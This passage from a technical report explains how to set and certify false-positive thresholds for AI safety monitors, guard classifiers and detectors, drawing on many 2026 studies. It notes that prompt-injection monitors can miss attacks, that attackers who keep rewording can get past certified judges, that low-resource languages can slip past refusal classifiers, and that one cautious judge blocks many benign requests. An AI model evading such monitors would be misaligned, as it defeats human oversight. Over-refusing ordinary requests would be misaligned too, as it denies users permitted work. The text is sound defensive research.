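| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.02 | 0.16 | OpenAI Moderation |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.02 | 0.24 | PHTest |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.02 | 0.27 | BeaverTails |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.03 | 0.27 | OpenAI Moderation |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.03 | 0.65 | PHTest |

All five did best on the same benchmark, a set of model responses called XSTest-Response. Granite Guardian's probabilities would have looked excellent to someone who tested it only there. But it wrongly flagged 72% of the prompts in PHTest, which are all harmless but sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues developed, had the lowest average error, but its error on its worst benchmark was still eight times its error on its best.

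Averaging calibration error over benign and harmful items can also hide poor calibration on the benign ones, where false positives occur. Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.03 on the harmful items in Hu's test and 0.73 on the benign ones. It flagged 85% of the benign items, usually with high confidence.

All six general-purpose models in that test were overconfident, averaging 94% confidence but 74% accuracy. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant and converts the result back to a probability. For Gemma, the best constant was about 6.2, which lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.68. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model.

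Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and preserves the order of the scores, so none of the models' flags changed. An operator using any other threshold has to convert it too. With Gemma's constant, a threshold of 0.9 becomes 0.59. An operator who rescaled the scores but kept the threshold at 0.9 would flag only items with an original score above 0.99999.

The correction may not hold for a new population either. Hu fitted the constant on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so both halves came from the same seven benchmarks and had about the same share of harmful items. An operator's traffic would come from different sources and have a different share of harmful items.

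In *CorrectGuard* (2026), Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman of Microsoft tested confidence estimates on unfamiliar data. They wanted a way to check guards when privacy rules prevent anyone from reading users' text. They trained separate models on 12 labelled datasets at a time to estimate the probability that a guard's decision was correct, then tested them on a thirteenth. Pairing each of five such models with each of three guards gave 15 combinations.

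Even the best pairing had a calibration error of 0.206, and the average across all 15 was 0.26. The estimates were more useful for ranking decisions. Their average AUROC for separating correct decisions from incorrect ones was 0.68, although pairings ranged from 0.55, barely better than chance, to 0.78. In one of the strongest pairings, the guard's accuracy was about 37 percentage points higher on the fifth of decisions with the highest estimates than on the fifth with the lowest.

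An operator could use such a ranking to accept the decisions most likely to be correct and send the rest to a stronger monitor or a human reviewer. Using the best model for each guard, Faulkner and colleagues could accept between 24% and 36% of decisions while keeping the error rate among those accepted at or below 10%. They needed labelled data to choose the cutoff, because the stated probabilities were too inaccurate to use for this. The 10% limit applies to all 13 datasets pooled together, so the error rate on any one of them could be much higher.

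## Setting a threshold from the population's own data

An operator whose old threshold fails can set a new one from the scores of benign items in its own population. The security firm can reuse the same 100 benign conversations that showed the old threshold had failed, as long as it chooses in advance the rule for setting the new one.

Each of the rules below sorts the benign scores and places a cutoff at one of them. The rules differ only in how many calibration scores they leave above the cutoff. The monitor flags items that score strictly above the cutoff, which is the same as setting the threshold at the next higher possible score.

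### Three rules for one budget

Suppose an operator has 200 benign items and a false positive budget of 5%.

The plain empirical quantile, the basic method described earlier, sets the cutoff at the 11th highest of the 200 calibration scores, which leaves 10 above it. This keeps the monitor within budget on those 200 items but doesn't guarantee that it will stay within budget on the next 200.

The conformal rank comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods based on exchangeability. Counting up from the lowest score, the cutoff is the score with rank

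k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where n is the number of benign items and α is the budget. Here 201 × 0.95 is 190.95, so k is 191 and nine scores remain above the cutoff.

The extra 1 stands for the next benign item. If that item is exchangeable with the calibration items, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The top 10 places are above the cutoff, so the chance of a flag is 10/201, just under 5%. But this is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, and the actual rate for any one set may be 3% or 8%.

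Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026) apply this rule in *SwarmReconGuard* to detectors for groups of software agents jointly probing a web service. They took the highest score from each of 299 benign request streams and set a 1% limit on false alarms. Since 300 × 0.99 is 297, the cutoff was the 297th-lowest score, which left two streams above it. In 160 benign test runs, the main detectors each raised zero to two false alarms. The guarantee covers only one decision per stream, and only for streams of similar length.

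The Neyman–Pearson rule limits the chance that the cutoff the operator actually gets is over budget. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, use it in a detector of images that someone has subtly altered to fool a classifier. It takes the lowest rank r for which

sum from i = r to n of C(n, i) × (1 − α)^i × α^(n − i) ≤ δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n, and δ is the chance of failure the operator accepts. With δ at 5%, r is 196, which leaves four scores above the cutoff. The operator can then be 95% confident that the realised false positive rate is at most 5%.

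### How far the realised rate can stray

To derive the spread of possible realised false positive rates, suppose no two items have the same score. A cutoff at any calibration item's score then has a realised false positive rate of exactly u, the share of the benign population that scores higher than that item.

A randomly drawn item has a 5% chance of being in the top 5% of its population, a 10% chance of being in the top 10%, and so on. So u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring item has the smallest u. If a rule leaves j scores above the cutoff, the realised rate is therefore the (j + 1)th smallest of n independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Such a quantity has a Beta distribution:

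realised rate ~ Beta(j + 1, n − j)

average realised rate = (j + 1) / (n + 1)

The (j + 1)th smallest number exceeds α exactly when no more than j of the n numbers are at or below α. This gives the chance of going over budget:

P(realised rate > α) = sum from i = 0 to j of C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n − i)

This is the sum in the Neyman–Pearson rule, counted from the top of the ranking instead of the bottom. The three rules compare as follows for 200 items and a 5% budget.

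| Rule | Scores above the cutoff | Average realised rate | Middle 95% of realised rates | Chance of exceeding 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 10 | 5.5% | 2.8% to 9.0% | 58% |
| Conformal rank | 9 | 5.0% | 2.4% to 8.4% | 45% |
| Neyman–Pearson | 4 | 2.5% | 0.8% to 5.0% | 2.6% |

A cutoff set by the conformal rank exceeds the error budget almost half the time, even when the rule works as intended. That may be fine for an operator that recalibrates every week, because the overshoots and undershoots average out. An operator that sets one threshold and publishes an error bound for it needs the Neyman–Pearson rule.

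The chance of failure in the last row is 2.6% instead of 5% because the cutoff can only move by whole ranks. Leaving five scores above the cutoff would raise the chance to 6.2%.

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound uses the same sum. An operator can therefore count the calibration scores above a cutoff of fixed rank and compute the one-sided bound as if it had chosen the threshold beforehand. The Neyman–Pearson guarantee requires independent items, though, so clustering makes the true spread wider than the table shows.

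### The smallest usable sample

The strictest cutoff these rules can choose is the highest calibration score. With no scores above it, the chance of exceeding the budget reduces to (1 − α)^n, the same formula as for a test with no flags. For 95% confidence this must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

The minimums are therefore the same as before: 59 benign items for a 5% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

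Even if the security firm sets the threshold at the highest score among its 100 conversations, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the realised rate will be above 1%. The lowest budget the firm can certify is about 3%, the bound calculated earlier for 100 conversations with no flags.

The conformal rank needs only 19 items for a 5% budget, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With 100 conversations and a 1% budget, it selects the highest score, which is the same cutoff the firm would use to certify a 3% budget. The firm could say that such cutoffs flag about 1% of benign conversations on average, or that it is 95% confident this one flags less than about 3%. It could not correctly claim 95% confidence that this cutoff flags less than 1%.

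### Unstable thresholds in practice

Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026) measured this instability directly in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*. Their detector looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer hides in a model's text so that the text can be identified later. A false positive is an unwatermarked response that the detector flags.

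They set a threshold for a 5% budget on 200 randomly chosen unwatermarked responses, measured the false positive rate on the other 800, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The rate averaged 4.84% but ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points. For the conformal rank, the Beta distribution and the chance error from testing on 800 responses together give a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so random sampling explains almost all of the variation.

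Recall also varied, averaging 77.8% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. An operator normally calibrates once and sees only one of these outcomes, so Samaraweera and Shekhar recommend reporting the variation alongside the result.

Some detectors have no stated false positive budget. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited intrusion detectors that track a computer's processes, files and network connections. These detectors commonly raise an alert when a score exceeds the highest one from a benign validation period. If validation and test scores are exchangeable, the expected false positive rate with n validation items is 1/(n + 1), so the amount of validation data determines the rate. For 100,000 benign test items, that would be about 10 false alarms with 9,999 validation items and about 1,000 with 99.

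In one example, setting the threshold from only a sample of the validation data raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464, even though the model and its test scores were the same. Moon and colleagues present this as an illustration with a single model, so it doesn't show how common such jumps are. They also note that each score in these detectors is a maximum over time windows, so a threshold set from a short period may be too low for a longer one.

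Using the same data to fit a score and choose its threshold can cause a larger error than having too little data. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) set separate thresholds for six kinds of text in a tool that looks for AI-generated writing in training data. It used the same 15 clean documents of each kind for both steps. With a 5% false-positive budget, the tool flagged 21.1% of clean test documents in three of the six kinds (encyclopedic, legal and clinical text). With a 1% budget, the rates were still 17.8% to 21.1%.

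The main cause is probably that the same 15 documents defined typical clean text and set the cutoff. The score measures how far a document is from typical clean text, so these documents would tend to score lower than new ones. Fifteen documents are also too few for either budget, but a cutoff at the highest score from 15 new documents would flag only 1 in 16 clean documents on average, or 6.25%.

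When Myakala and colleagues set the thresholds from a separate pool of 100 documents of each kind, the false positive rates fell to between 4.4% and 6.7%. These rates are encouraging, but each comes from at most 90 test documents. Four flags in 90 give an exact interval of about 1% to 11%. Most of the text also came from templates, so real legal or clinical documents could behave differently.

### Tied scores

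Monitors that give whole-number scores produce many ties. Suppose a monitor scores 200 benign conversations from 1 to 10, and 3 of them get a 10 and 12 get a 9. Flagging only the 10s gives a false positive rate of 1.5% on these conversations, and flagging the 9s as well gives 7.5%. A 5% budget therefore allows flagging only the 10s, which leaves 3.5 percentage points unused. The whole-number monitor that Alfano and colleagues tested also left part of its budget unused.

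The Neyman–Pearson cutoff is the 196th lowest score, which is a 9. Wan and Yang point out that the guarantee still holds with tied scores if the monitor flags only scores strictly above the cutoff, which here are the 10s. If it also flagged the 9s, it would flag 15 of the 200 conversations instead of 3.

Ties at the top of the scale are worse, because they set a minimum false positive rate. If 12% of benign items get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 12% of benign items. Pramod and colleagues found minimums of 63% and 86% for two monitors, against a budget of 10%, so no amount of calibration data could give either monitor a usable threshold.

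These monitors screened for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads. The benign transcripts also contained planted instructions, but the agent had refused to follow them. The monitor with the 63% floor rated the intent of all the tasks in the conversation together. A version that read the same conversation but rated only the agent's current action caught 99.7% of attacks within the budget. A floor like this is a reason to change the monitor's prompt or replace the monitor.

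Finer scores can help with milder ties. Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings per message for most of their monitors, which separates a conversation rated 10 every time from one rated 10 only twice. An operator could also flag a random share of the tied items, but might then treat two identical conversations differently.

### When an average guarantee fails a group

Even within a narrow population, a threshold's guarantee can hold overall but not for a smaller group. Statisticians call a guarantee marginal if it holds on average over all traffic, and group-wise if it holds within each named group.

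Bedside monitors in intensive care raise many false alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) describe a system that silences alarms that look false. They chose its settings so that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of the alarms it silences are genuine.

The system reads the heart's electrical signal and, where available, a pulse or blood pressure signal. About 6% of the evaluated alarms had no usable pulse or blood pressure signal. In this group, 16 of the 213 silenced alarms (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) among alarms with all the signals. The overall share of silenced alarms that were genuine stayed within the budget because the group with the missing signal was small.

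These counts combine three repetitions of the experiment that reuse many of the same alarms, so they overstate the amount of evidence. The smaller group exceeded 5% in two of the three repetitions, and the interval for the worst one ran from 3.8% to 18.1%. The group also had the higher share in all three when the budget was 10%. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The guarantee limits the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, which is not a false positive rate. It doesn't limit the share of genuine alarms that the system silences. One version with a 10% budget silenced 690 of 4,323 genuine alarms, or 16%, although these were only 6.8% of the alarms it silenced. An operator should check which items a published guarantee counts in the denominator.

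Guaranteeing a monitor's false positive rate in every group requires a separate calculation for each one. Certifying a 1% budget takes at least 299 benign items per group. With five groups, an operator who wants 95% confidence that all are within budget can allow each a 1% chance of failure, which raises the minimum to 459 items per group, or 2,295 in total.

Syed and Yasaei conclude that their smaller group has too few alarms to certify separately. They suggest that the system could let alarms sound when the signal is missing, which would have little downside because the group is small. A monitor's operator could likewise send a small group's flags to a human reviewer instead of blocking automatically. Alternatively, the operator could use data from similar groups.

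### Choosing among candidates

All three threshold rules fix a rank in advance. An operator who instead compares several monitors, prompts or thresholds and keeps the best one faces the selection problem described earlier and needs either fresh data or a correction for it.

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with language models that answer only "block" or "allow". Such a monitor has no threshold to adjust, so they changed its prompt. Their budget limits missed attacks instead of false positives.

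They generated 20 candidate prompts from training data and tested them all on separate labelled data. For each prompt, they computed a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of attacks it missed. They accepted a 10% chance of error overall and used the Bonferroni correction, so each prompt's bound was allowed a 0.5% chance of error. Among the prompts whose bound was within the limit on missed attacks, they kept the one that allowed the largest number of benign requests.

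The correction has a large effect in small samples. One of the datasets had 149 attacks for certification. With a 10% limit on missed attacks, a single prompt chosen beforehand could miss nine of them and still pass, while any one of 20 candidates could miss only five. In 4 of 12 settings, no candidate passed.

A second method writes new prompts in response to earlier certification results. This would ordinarily invalidate the certificates, because the prompts could gradually adapt to the certification data. Jawad and colleagues prevent this by limiting the information the search receives. The search first computes an error bound from the training data. If that bound is more conservative than the one from the certification data, the search receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. Otherwise it receives a rounded estimate, and each failed check uses up part of the allowed error.

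This method certified a prompt in all 12 settings. Whenever either method certified a prompt, the share of attacks missed on the test data was within the limit. But this method's prompts could be very cautious. On one dataset with a 10% limit, its prompt allowed only 58% of benign requests, while the best of the 20 fixed candidates allowed 84%. The guarantee applies only to attacks like those in the certification data, not to an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it gets through.

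In the ICU study, Syed and Yasaei compared choosing a threshold with and without a correction, trying 59 possible thresholds in each of 15 runs. When they chose the threshold that silenced the most alarms with an observed error share of at most 5%, the error share on new data exceeded 5% in 10 runs. When they required an uncorrected Clopper–Pearson bound of at most 5%, a threshold passed in 14 runs, and the error share on new data exceeded 5% in 3 of them. With the Bonferroni correction, a threshold again passed in 14 runs, and none exceeded 5%. The corrected method silenced 57% of false alarms on average, compared with 83% for the choice based on observed errors alone.

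Considering more candidates can therefore leave the operator unable to certify any setting. In a stricter version of the test, with separate data for selection and certification, starting from 885 candidate settings produced a certified one in only 1 of the 15 runs. When the selection data also determined how many candidates to consider, 8 runs succeeded. Syed and Yasaei devised this approach after seeing the set of 885 do badly, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

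Testing candidates in a fixed order would avoid the correction, but in 15 of their 18 runs, the first candidate silenced no alarms, so there was nothing to measure and the test stopped immediately. A false positive rate avoids this problem because every benign item counts in the denominator, even if the monitor flags none.

### The price in recall

A more cautious cutoff catches fewer attacks. Suppose benign and harmful scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and harmful scores are two standard deviations higher on average. At a false positive rate of exactly 5%, the monitor would have 64% recall. The table shows the average realised false positive rate when the operator uses the Neyman–Pearson rule to certify a 5% budget, and the recall at that rate.

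| Benign calibration items | Average realised false positive rate | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1.7% | 45% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 63% |

The minimum sample is enough to certify the budget, but using it lowers recall by 19 points in this example. Most of that loss comes from uncertainty about the benign scores, so collecting more benign data can raise recall without changing the monitor.

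Tightening the budget also lowers recall. In one of Samaraweera and Shekhar's splits, the published figures imply that the watermark detector caught about 85% of watermarked responses with a threshold set for a 5% budget, and about 61% with one set for 1%. The jailbreak detectors discussed earlier lost even more recall in some cases when researchers recalibrated them on real users' prompts.

A second check can reduce false positives. Wan and Yang's detector flags an image only if its score exceeds the cutoff and a separate, fixed classifier also marks it. The classifier can only remove flags, so the bound on false positives still holds. Because it may also remove correct flags, Wan and Yang require a separate test on attacks.

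They set aside 50,000 normal images for calibration. On the main test, their detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks with 27 false alarms in 100,000 normal images. The strongest alternative caught 95.56% with 89 false alarms. The attackers had tried to fool the image classifier but not the detector, so an attacker who targeted both might evade detection more often.

The firm needs a new recall interval too, because the old one applies only to the old threshold. Suppose the firm sets the new threshold at the highest of its 100 benign scores, and the monitor then catches 11 of the 20 harmful conversations instead of 15. Recall falls from 75% to 55%, with an exact 95% interval of 32% to 77%. The usual formula still applies because the firm didn't use the harmful conversations to choose the threshold.

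To have 95% confidence in both bounds together, the firm can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each. The smallest benign sample for a 1% budget then rises from 299 to 368. If the firm lowers the threshold after seeing the low recall, it will need either fresh benign conversations to bound the false positive rate again or a correction that covers both thresholds.

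## Borrowing data when the population is too small

Many operating populations have too few labelled items to support a useful guarantee on their own. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, encountered this problem with a personal assistant that reuses stored responses. A small classifier predicts the user's intent, and if its confidence is above a threshold, the assistant reuses the stored response for that intent. Basu looked for thresholds at which, with 90% confidence, at most 10% of queries would get a wrong stored response.

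The pooled calibration set of 549 queries easily supported such a threshold. Of the eight intents considered separately, only checking the calendar did, with 167 calibration queries. The other seven had between 32 and 78 each. In a second dataset, the largest intent had only 16, and none supported a threshold. Basu recommends about 120 labelled queries per intent.

That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that doesn't account for how rare the errors are. The exact binomial bound would need only 22 queries, as long as none of them got a wrong stored response. A strict confidence threshold makes an error-free sample more likely, but the assistant can then reuse fewer responses. An operator should still try the exact bound before borrowing data.

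Basu also borrowed from the first dataset to help the second, which had 134 calibration queries in total. For each possible error rate, a program places simulated bets that pay off if the true rate is lower, and it rules out the rates against which it would have won a lot of money. The borrowed data influence only how the program bets, mostly in the early rounds, so a poor match can loosen the bound but can't invalidate it. The gain was small. With a 5% limit, borrowing let the assistant reuse responses for 6.9% of queries instead of 5.5%, and with a 10% limit it made no difference. Methods that gain more from other groups' data generally have to assume more about how similar the groups are.

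### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines a group's own counts with what the other groups suggest. In the beta-binomial model, each group has its own true false positive rate, and these rates follow a beta distribution across groups. That distribution, called the prior, acts like a + b extra items, a of them flagged:

estimate = (flags + a) / (items + a + b)

Suppose we base a prior on the developer's other groups, and it is worth 100 items at 2%, so a is 2 and b is 98. The security firm's 8 flags in 100 then give an estimate of 10/200, or 5%. The 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 8.4%, compared with 3.5% to 15.2% from the firm's data alone.

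If the firm's true rate is about 2%, pooling improves the estimate by cutting its standard error from 1.4 percentage points to 0.7. But if the true rate is 8%, the estimate will average only 5% over repeated samples, and the supposed 95% interval will lie entirely below the true rate about 45% of the time.

The prior causes this because it implies that only about one group in 400 has a rate above 8%. That assumption might be reasonable for a new group of ordinary chat users, but it's much harder to defend for security work, where benign requests resemble attacks.

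The operator can estimate the prior's strength from how much the other groups differ. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a model in which the weight on a group's own estimate is

weight = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance of the group's estimate)

The rest of the weight goes to the value the model predicts from the other groups. A group with few items has a large sampling variance, so its estimate borrows the most from the other groups and is distorted the most if the group really is different. With only three or four groups, the estimate of the variance between them is little better than a guess.

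Pooling may not help much even when it does no harm. Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 labelled answers each. Pulling the estimates towards a common average barely reduced their error.

A more flexible prior may help with unusual groups. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) models repeated tests of one AI system with a mixture of beta distributions, and its estimates from five trials per task closely tracked a reference based on 80. A mixture can give groups with high rates their own cluster instead of pulling every group towards one average. But it can't learn about such a cluster if none of the other groups belong to it. The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists borrowing "without erasing rare groups" as an open problem.

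### Using a broader group's threshold

A small group can also use the threshold of a larger group that contains it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests this with models that answer multiple-choice questions only when they are confident enough. The questions are arranged in a tree, with all questions at the top and narrower groups, such as levels of difficulty, below. Each question goes first to the narrowest group with a certified threshold. If the model's confidence falls below that threshold, the question moves up to the next group.

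On one benchmark, two of the three models stayed within the error limit in all 500 resampled tests, but their share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold for everything.

Groups with fewer than 30 calibration items use the parent group's threshold, which controls only the average error over the questions that reach the parent. A small, difficult group could therefore exceed the error limit without anyone noticing.

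The strict guarantee also requires separate calibration data for each level of the tree, which is difficult when data are scarce. Salem and colleagues reused the same data at every level by default. Their allowance for this reuse averaged less than one percentage point but reached about 34 points in the worst case, on the smaller benchmark.

### One threshold function for overlapping groups

Groups often overlap. A conversation can be both in Welsh and about security, and an operator may have only a handful of those. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, fit a single threshold function for all the groups at once. For these two groups it would be

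threshold = base + security adjustment (if about security) + Welsh adjustment (if in Welsh)

A Welsh conversation about security gets both adjustments, so its threshold draws on all the other security conversations and all the other Welsh ones.

Quantile regression finds the base and the adjustments by minimising a total penalty over the benign calibration items. For a 5% budget, an item above its threshold adds 0.95 times its distance from the threshold, and an item below adds 0.05 times its distance. Raising the security adjustment therefore reduces the penalty when more than 5% of the security conversations are above their thresholds, and lowering it reduces the penalty when fewer than 5% are. At the minimum, about 5% of the items in each named group are above their thresholds, even when the groups overlap.

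Ordinary quantile regression can exceed the budget on new items because it fits the calibration data too closely. Gibbs and colleagues therefore include each new item in the fit. The average false positive rate in every named group is then at most the budget and, if no scores are tied, at least about

budget − number of groups / number of calibration items in the group

With five groups, a 5% budget and 1,000 calibration items in one group, that group's average rate will be between 4.5% and 5%. With 100 items, the lower limit is zero, so the monitor might flag almost nothing in that group and miss most attacks.

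This guarantee, like that of the conformal rank, holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, point out that one can infer little from such an average about any one small calibration set. The guarantee also doesn't cover Welsh conversations about security as a separate group unless the operator names them as one. Adding the two adjustments may give the wrong threshold for those conversations.

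A simpler option is to calibrate each group separately and give every item the highest threshold among its groups. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that the equivalent rule for prediction sets keeps the average error in every group within its limit. For a monitor, raising the threshold never increases false positives, but it can reduce recall. They also calibrated the combined rule directly, and neither approach was consistently better in their experiments.

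*Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses known facts about the whole population. If logs show that security conversations make up 1% of benign traffic but they are 2% of the calibration set, the method gives them less weight. In large samples, this makes the overall threshold steadier by an amount that depends on how much the group differs from the rest. In the invented test set, where the monitor flags 8% of security conversations and about 0.7% of the rest, knowing security's share would remove less than 1% of the variance in the realised false positive rate. The method also wouldn't give security conversations their own guarantee.

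Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, borrow data for each item from others whose scores behave similarly, regardless of group. They report smaller differences between patient groups on medical data. They prove the guarantee only for the population as a whole, so an operator would still have to test each group that matters.

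### Thin groups in a survey

Separate thresholds can work less well than expected even when the groups are known. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) predicted how positive or negative 4,591 Americans expected the impact of AI to be, on a five-level scale. For each person, their method produced a set of possible answers that should contain the real one 90% of the time. They divided the people into 12 groups by race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration items per group.

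With one threshold for everyone, the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points over 100 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds for each group widened it to 14.7. Rafe and Das then moved each group's threshold part of the way back towards the common one, giving the group's own threshold a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the group's size. This weight was 39% for the smallest group and 88% for the largest. The gap narrowed to 13.3 points, about the same as with one threshold.

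Much of that gap is probably chance, because the test groups were small too. When Rafe and Das averaged each group's coverage over all the splits, a single threshold gave between 86.7% and 92.3%, a range of only 5.6 points. Separate thresholds raised coverage for the worst-covered group, non-Hispanic Black college graduates, from 86.7% to 92.5%, but added an average of 0.44 answers to each set. An operator worried about one group might accept larger sets for that improvement, even though the gap across all 12 groups got wider.

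### Reweighting data from another population

An operator can also weight borrowed items so that the borrowed data resemble its own population. The right weights depend on what differs between the borrowed data and that population.

Suppose only prevalence differs, so harmful items are of the same kind in both populations, and so are benign ones. If prevalence is p in the borrowed data and q in the operating population, the weights are

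weight of each harmful item = q / p

weight of each benign item = (1 − q) / (1 − p)

Every benign item gets the same weight, so a threshold set from benign scores stays the same, and only precision changes. With a 1% false positive rate and 80% recall, precision drops from 81% to 45% when prevalence falls from 5% to 1%.

If the content differs, benign items need different weights:

weight = share of such items in the operating population / their share in the borrowed data

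Suppose a company's benign traffic is 50% security work, 40% programming and 10% general chat. It borrows the developer's 10,000 benign conversations, which are 1% security work, 9% programming and 90% general chat. Each security conversation gets a weight of 50, each programming conversation 4.4 and each general chat 0.11. The weighted false positive rate is 5.25%, compared with 0.8% before weighting.

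That estimate depends mostly on the 100 security conversations. A standard formula shows how much information uneven weights leave:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The estimated effective sample size is about 373, so the 10,000 conversations give roughly as precise an estimate as 373 drawn from the company's own traffic. This slightly overstates the precision, because the monitor also flags the heavily weighted conversations most often. That raises the standard error to about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 373 independent conversations.

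For a firm that does only security work, conversations on other subjects get zero weight, which leaves only the original 100. Weighting by subject therefore adds no data for the firm that needs it most. The firm could instead weight by finer features, so that programming conversations that resemble security work get some weight. A common way to do this is to train a classifier to distinguish the two populations and calculate the weights from its probabilities.

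*Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Lee, Jung and Hong, 2026) uses estimated weights to predict Americans' current cholesterol levels from older health surveys. The method requires every kind of item in the new population to occur in the old one. It also assumes that items with the same features behave the same way in both, so for a monitor, benign conversations with the same features must have the same distribution of scores in both populations. Errors in the estimated weights weaken the guarantee.

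Weighted conformal methods also count the new item's weight, treating its score as if it were above every threshold. In the example, a new security conversation would account for 50 of the 10,050 units of weight, which uses about half of a 1% budget before the operator has counted any high scores.

Weighting can make results worse for groups with little data. When Rafe and Das used the survey's own weights to set group thresholds, the coverage gap grew to 17.7 points, the largest of any method they tried with that predictor. If the groups don't overlap and each has a reliable threshold, the operator doesn't need weights, because any mixture of groups that are each within budget is also within budget.

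### A few examples in a new language

Sometimes a monitor ranks items well in a new population and only the threshold is wrong. Aziz, Hanif and Koto found this in three open language models (*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, 2026). They identified a direction in each model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, using prompts in ten widely used languages. The direction usually also separated them in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. But harmful prompts in these languages scored lower, so a threshold set on the widely used languages could miss them.

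One or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold. With so few examples, resetting the threshold usually worked better than learning a new direction.

Aziz and colleagues then used a classifier based on several such directions to make the models refuse harmful prompts. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged over the six languages.

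| Model | Original model | Classifier from larger languages | With 32 examples per class added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

For Llama, the classifier from the larger languages made results worse, and only examples in the target language fixed the problem. Calibration in one of the six languages also transferred to the rest better for some models than for others. Llama's average F1 score was 0.804 in the language that supplied the examples and 0.628 in the rest. The two scores were almost identical for Gemma, at 0.912 and 0.908, and were 0.843 and 0.792 for Qwen. An operator therefore can't assume that a method that transfers well on one model will do so on another.

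These thresholds also don't enforce a false positive budget, because Aziz and colleagues chose them to maximise F1. With the added examples, Qwen refused 25.6% of harmless Sinhala prompts, up from 11.6%. A few examples can provide a good starting threshold, but they can't certify that its false positive rate is low. Even if a monitor flagged none of 32 harmless examples, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate would be 8.9%.

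### Machine labels with a human check

If the population has plenty of traffic but few labels, the operator can use prediction-powered inference, the method Arawjo recommends for correcting a language model's labels with a random sample of human ones:

estimate = average machine label over all items + average of (human label − machine label) over the checked items

In the earlier example, people checked 100 of 1,000 flagged conversations, and the eight-point difference they found lowered the estimated share of harmless ones from 70% to 62%. How precise that is depends on how often the model and the people disagree:

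variance = (share of disagreements − (average difference)²) / number checked

Suppose the human and machine labels disagreed on 12 of the 100 conversations. Using both sets of labels, the 95% interval would be 62% plus or minus 6.3 points, compared with 60% plus or minus 9.1 points using the human labels alone. Both intervals allow for people having checked a tenth of the conversations. But if the labels disagreed on 30 conversations, with the same average difference, the interval using both would be plus or minus 10.1 points, wider than with the human labels alone.

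The method narrows the interval only if the differences vary less than the human labels do. This is hard to achieve when harm is rare. If 1% of items are harmful, the model helps estimate prevalence only if it disagrees with people on fewer than about 1% of items.

In a test by Kawano and colleagues with 34 types of task, adding weak predictions to the labels raised the typical error from 8.2 percentage points to about 10.5. A tuned version, which multiplies the predictions by a factor estimated from the data, brought the error back to between 8.0 and 8.2. With a much better predictor, the tuned and untuned versions both had an error of 7.4 points.

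Combining the tuned version with pooling reduced the error to 5.9 points for the better predictor. Much of the improvement came from using the predictor's average for each type of task, which let the model pull each estimate towards a value suited to that task instead of a common average. Averaged over all task types, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time, so coverage could have been worse for unusual types.

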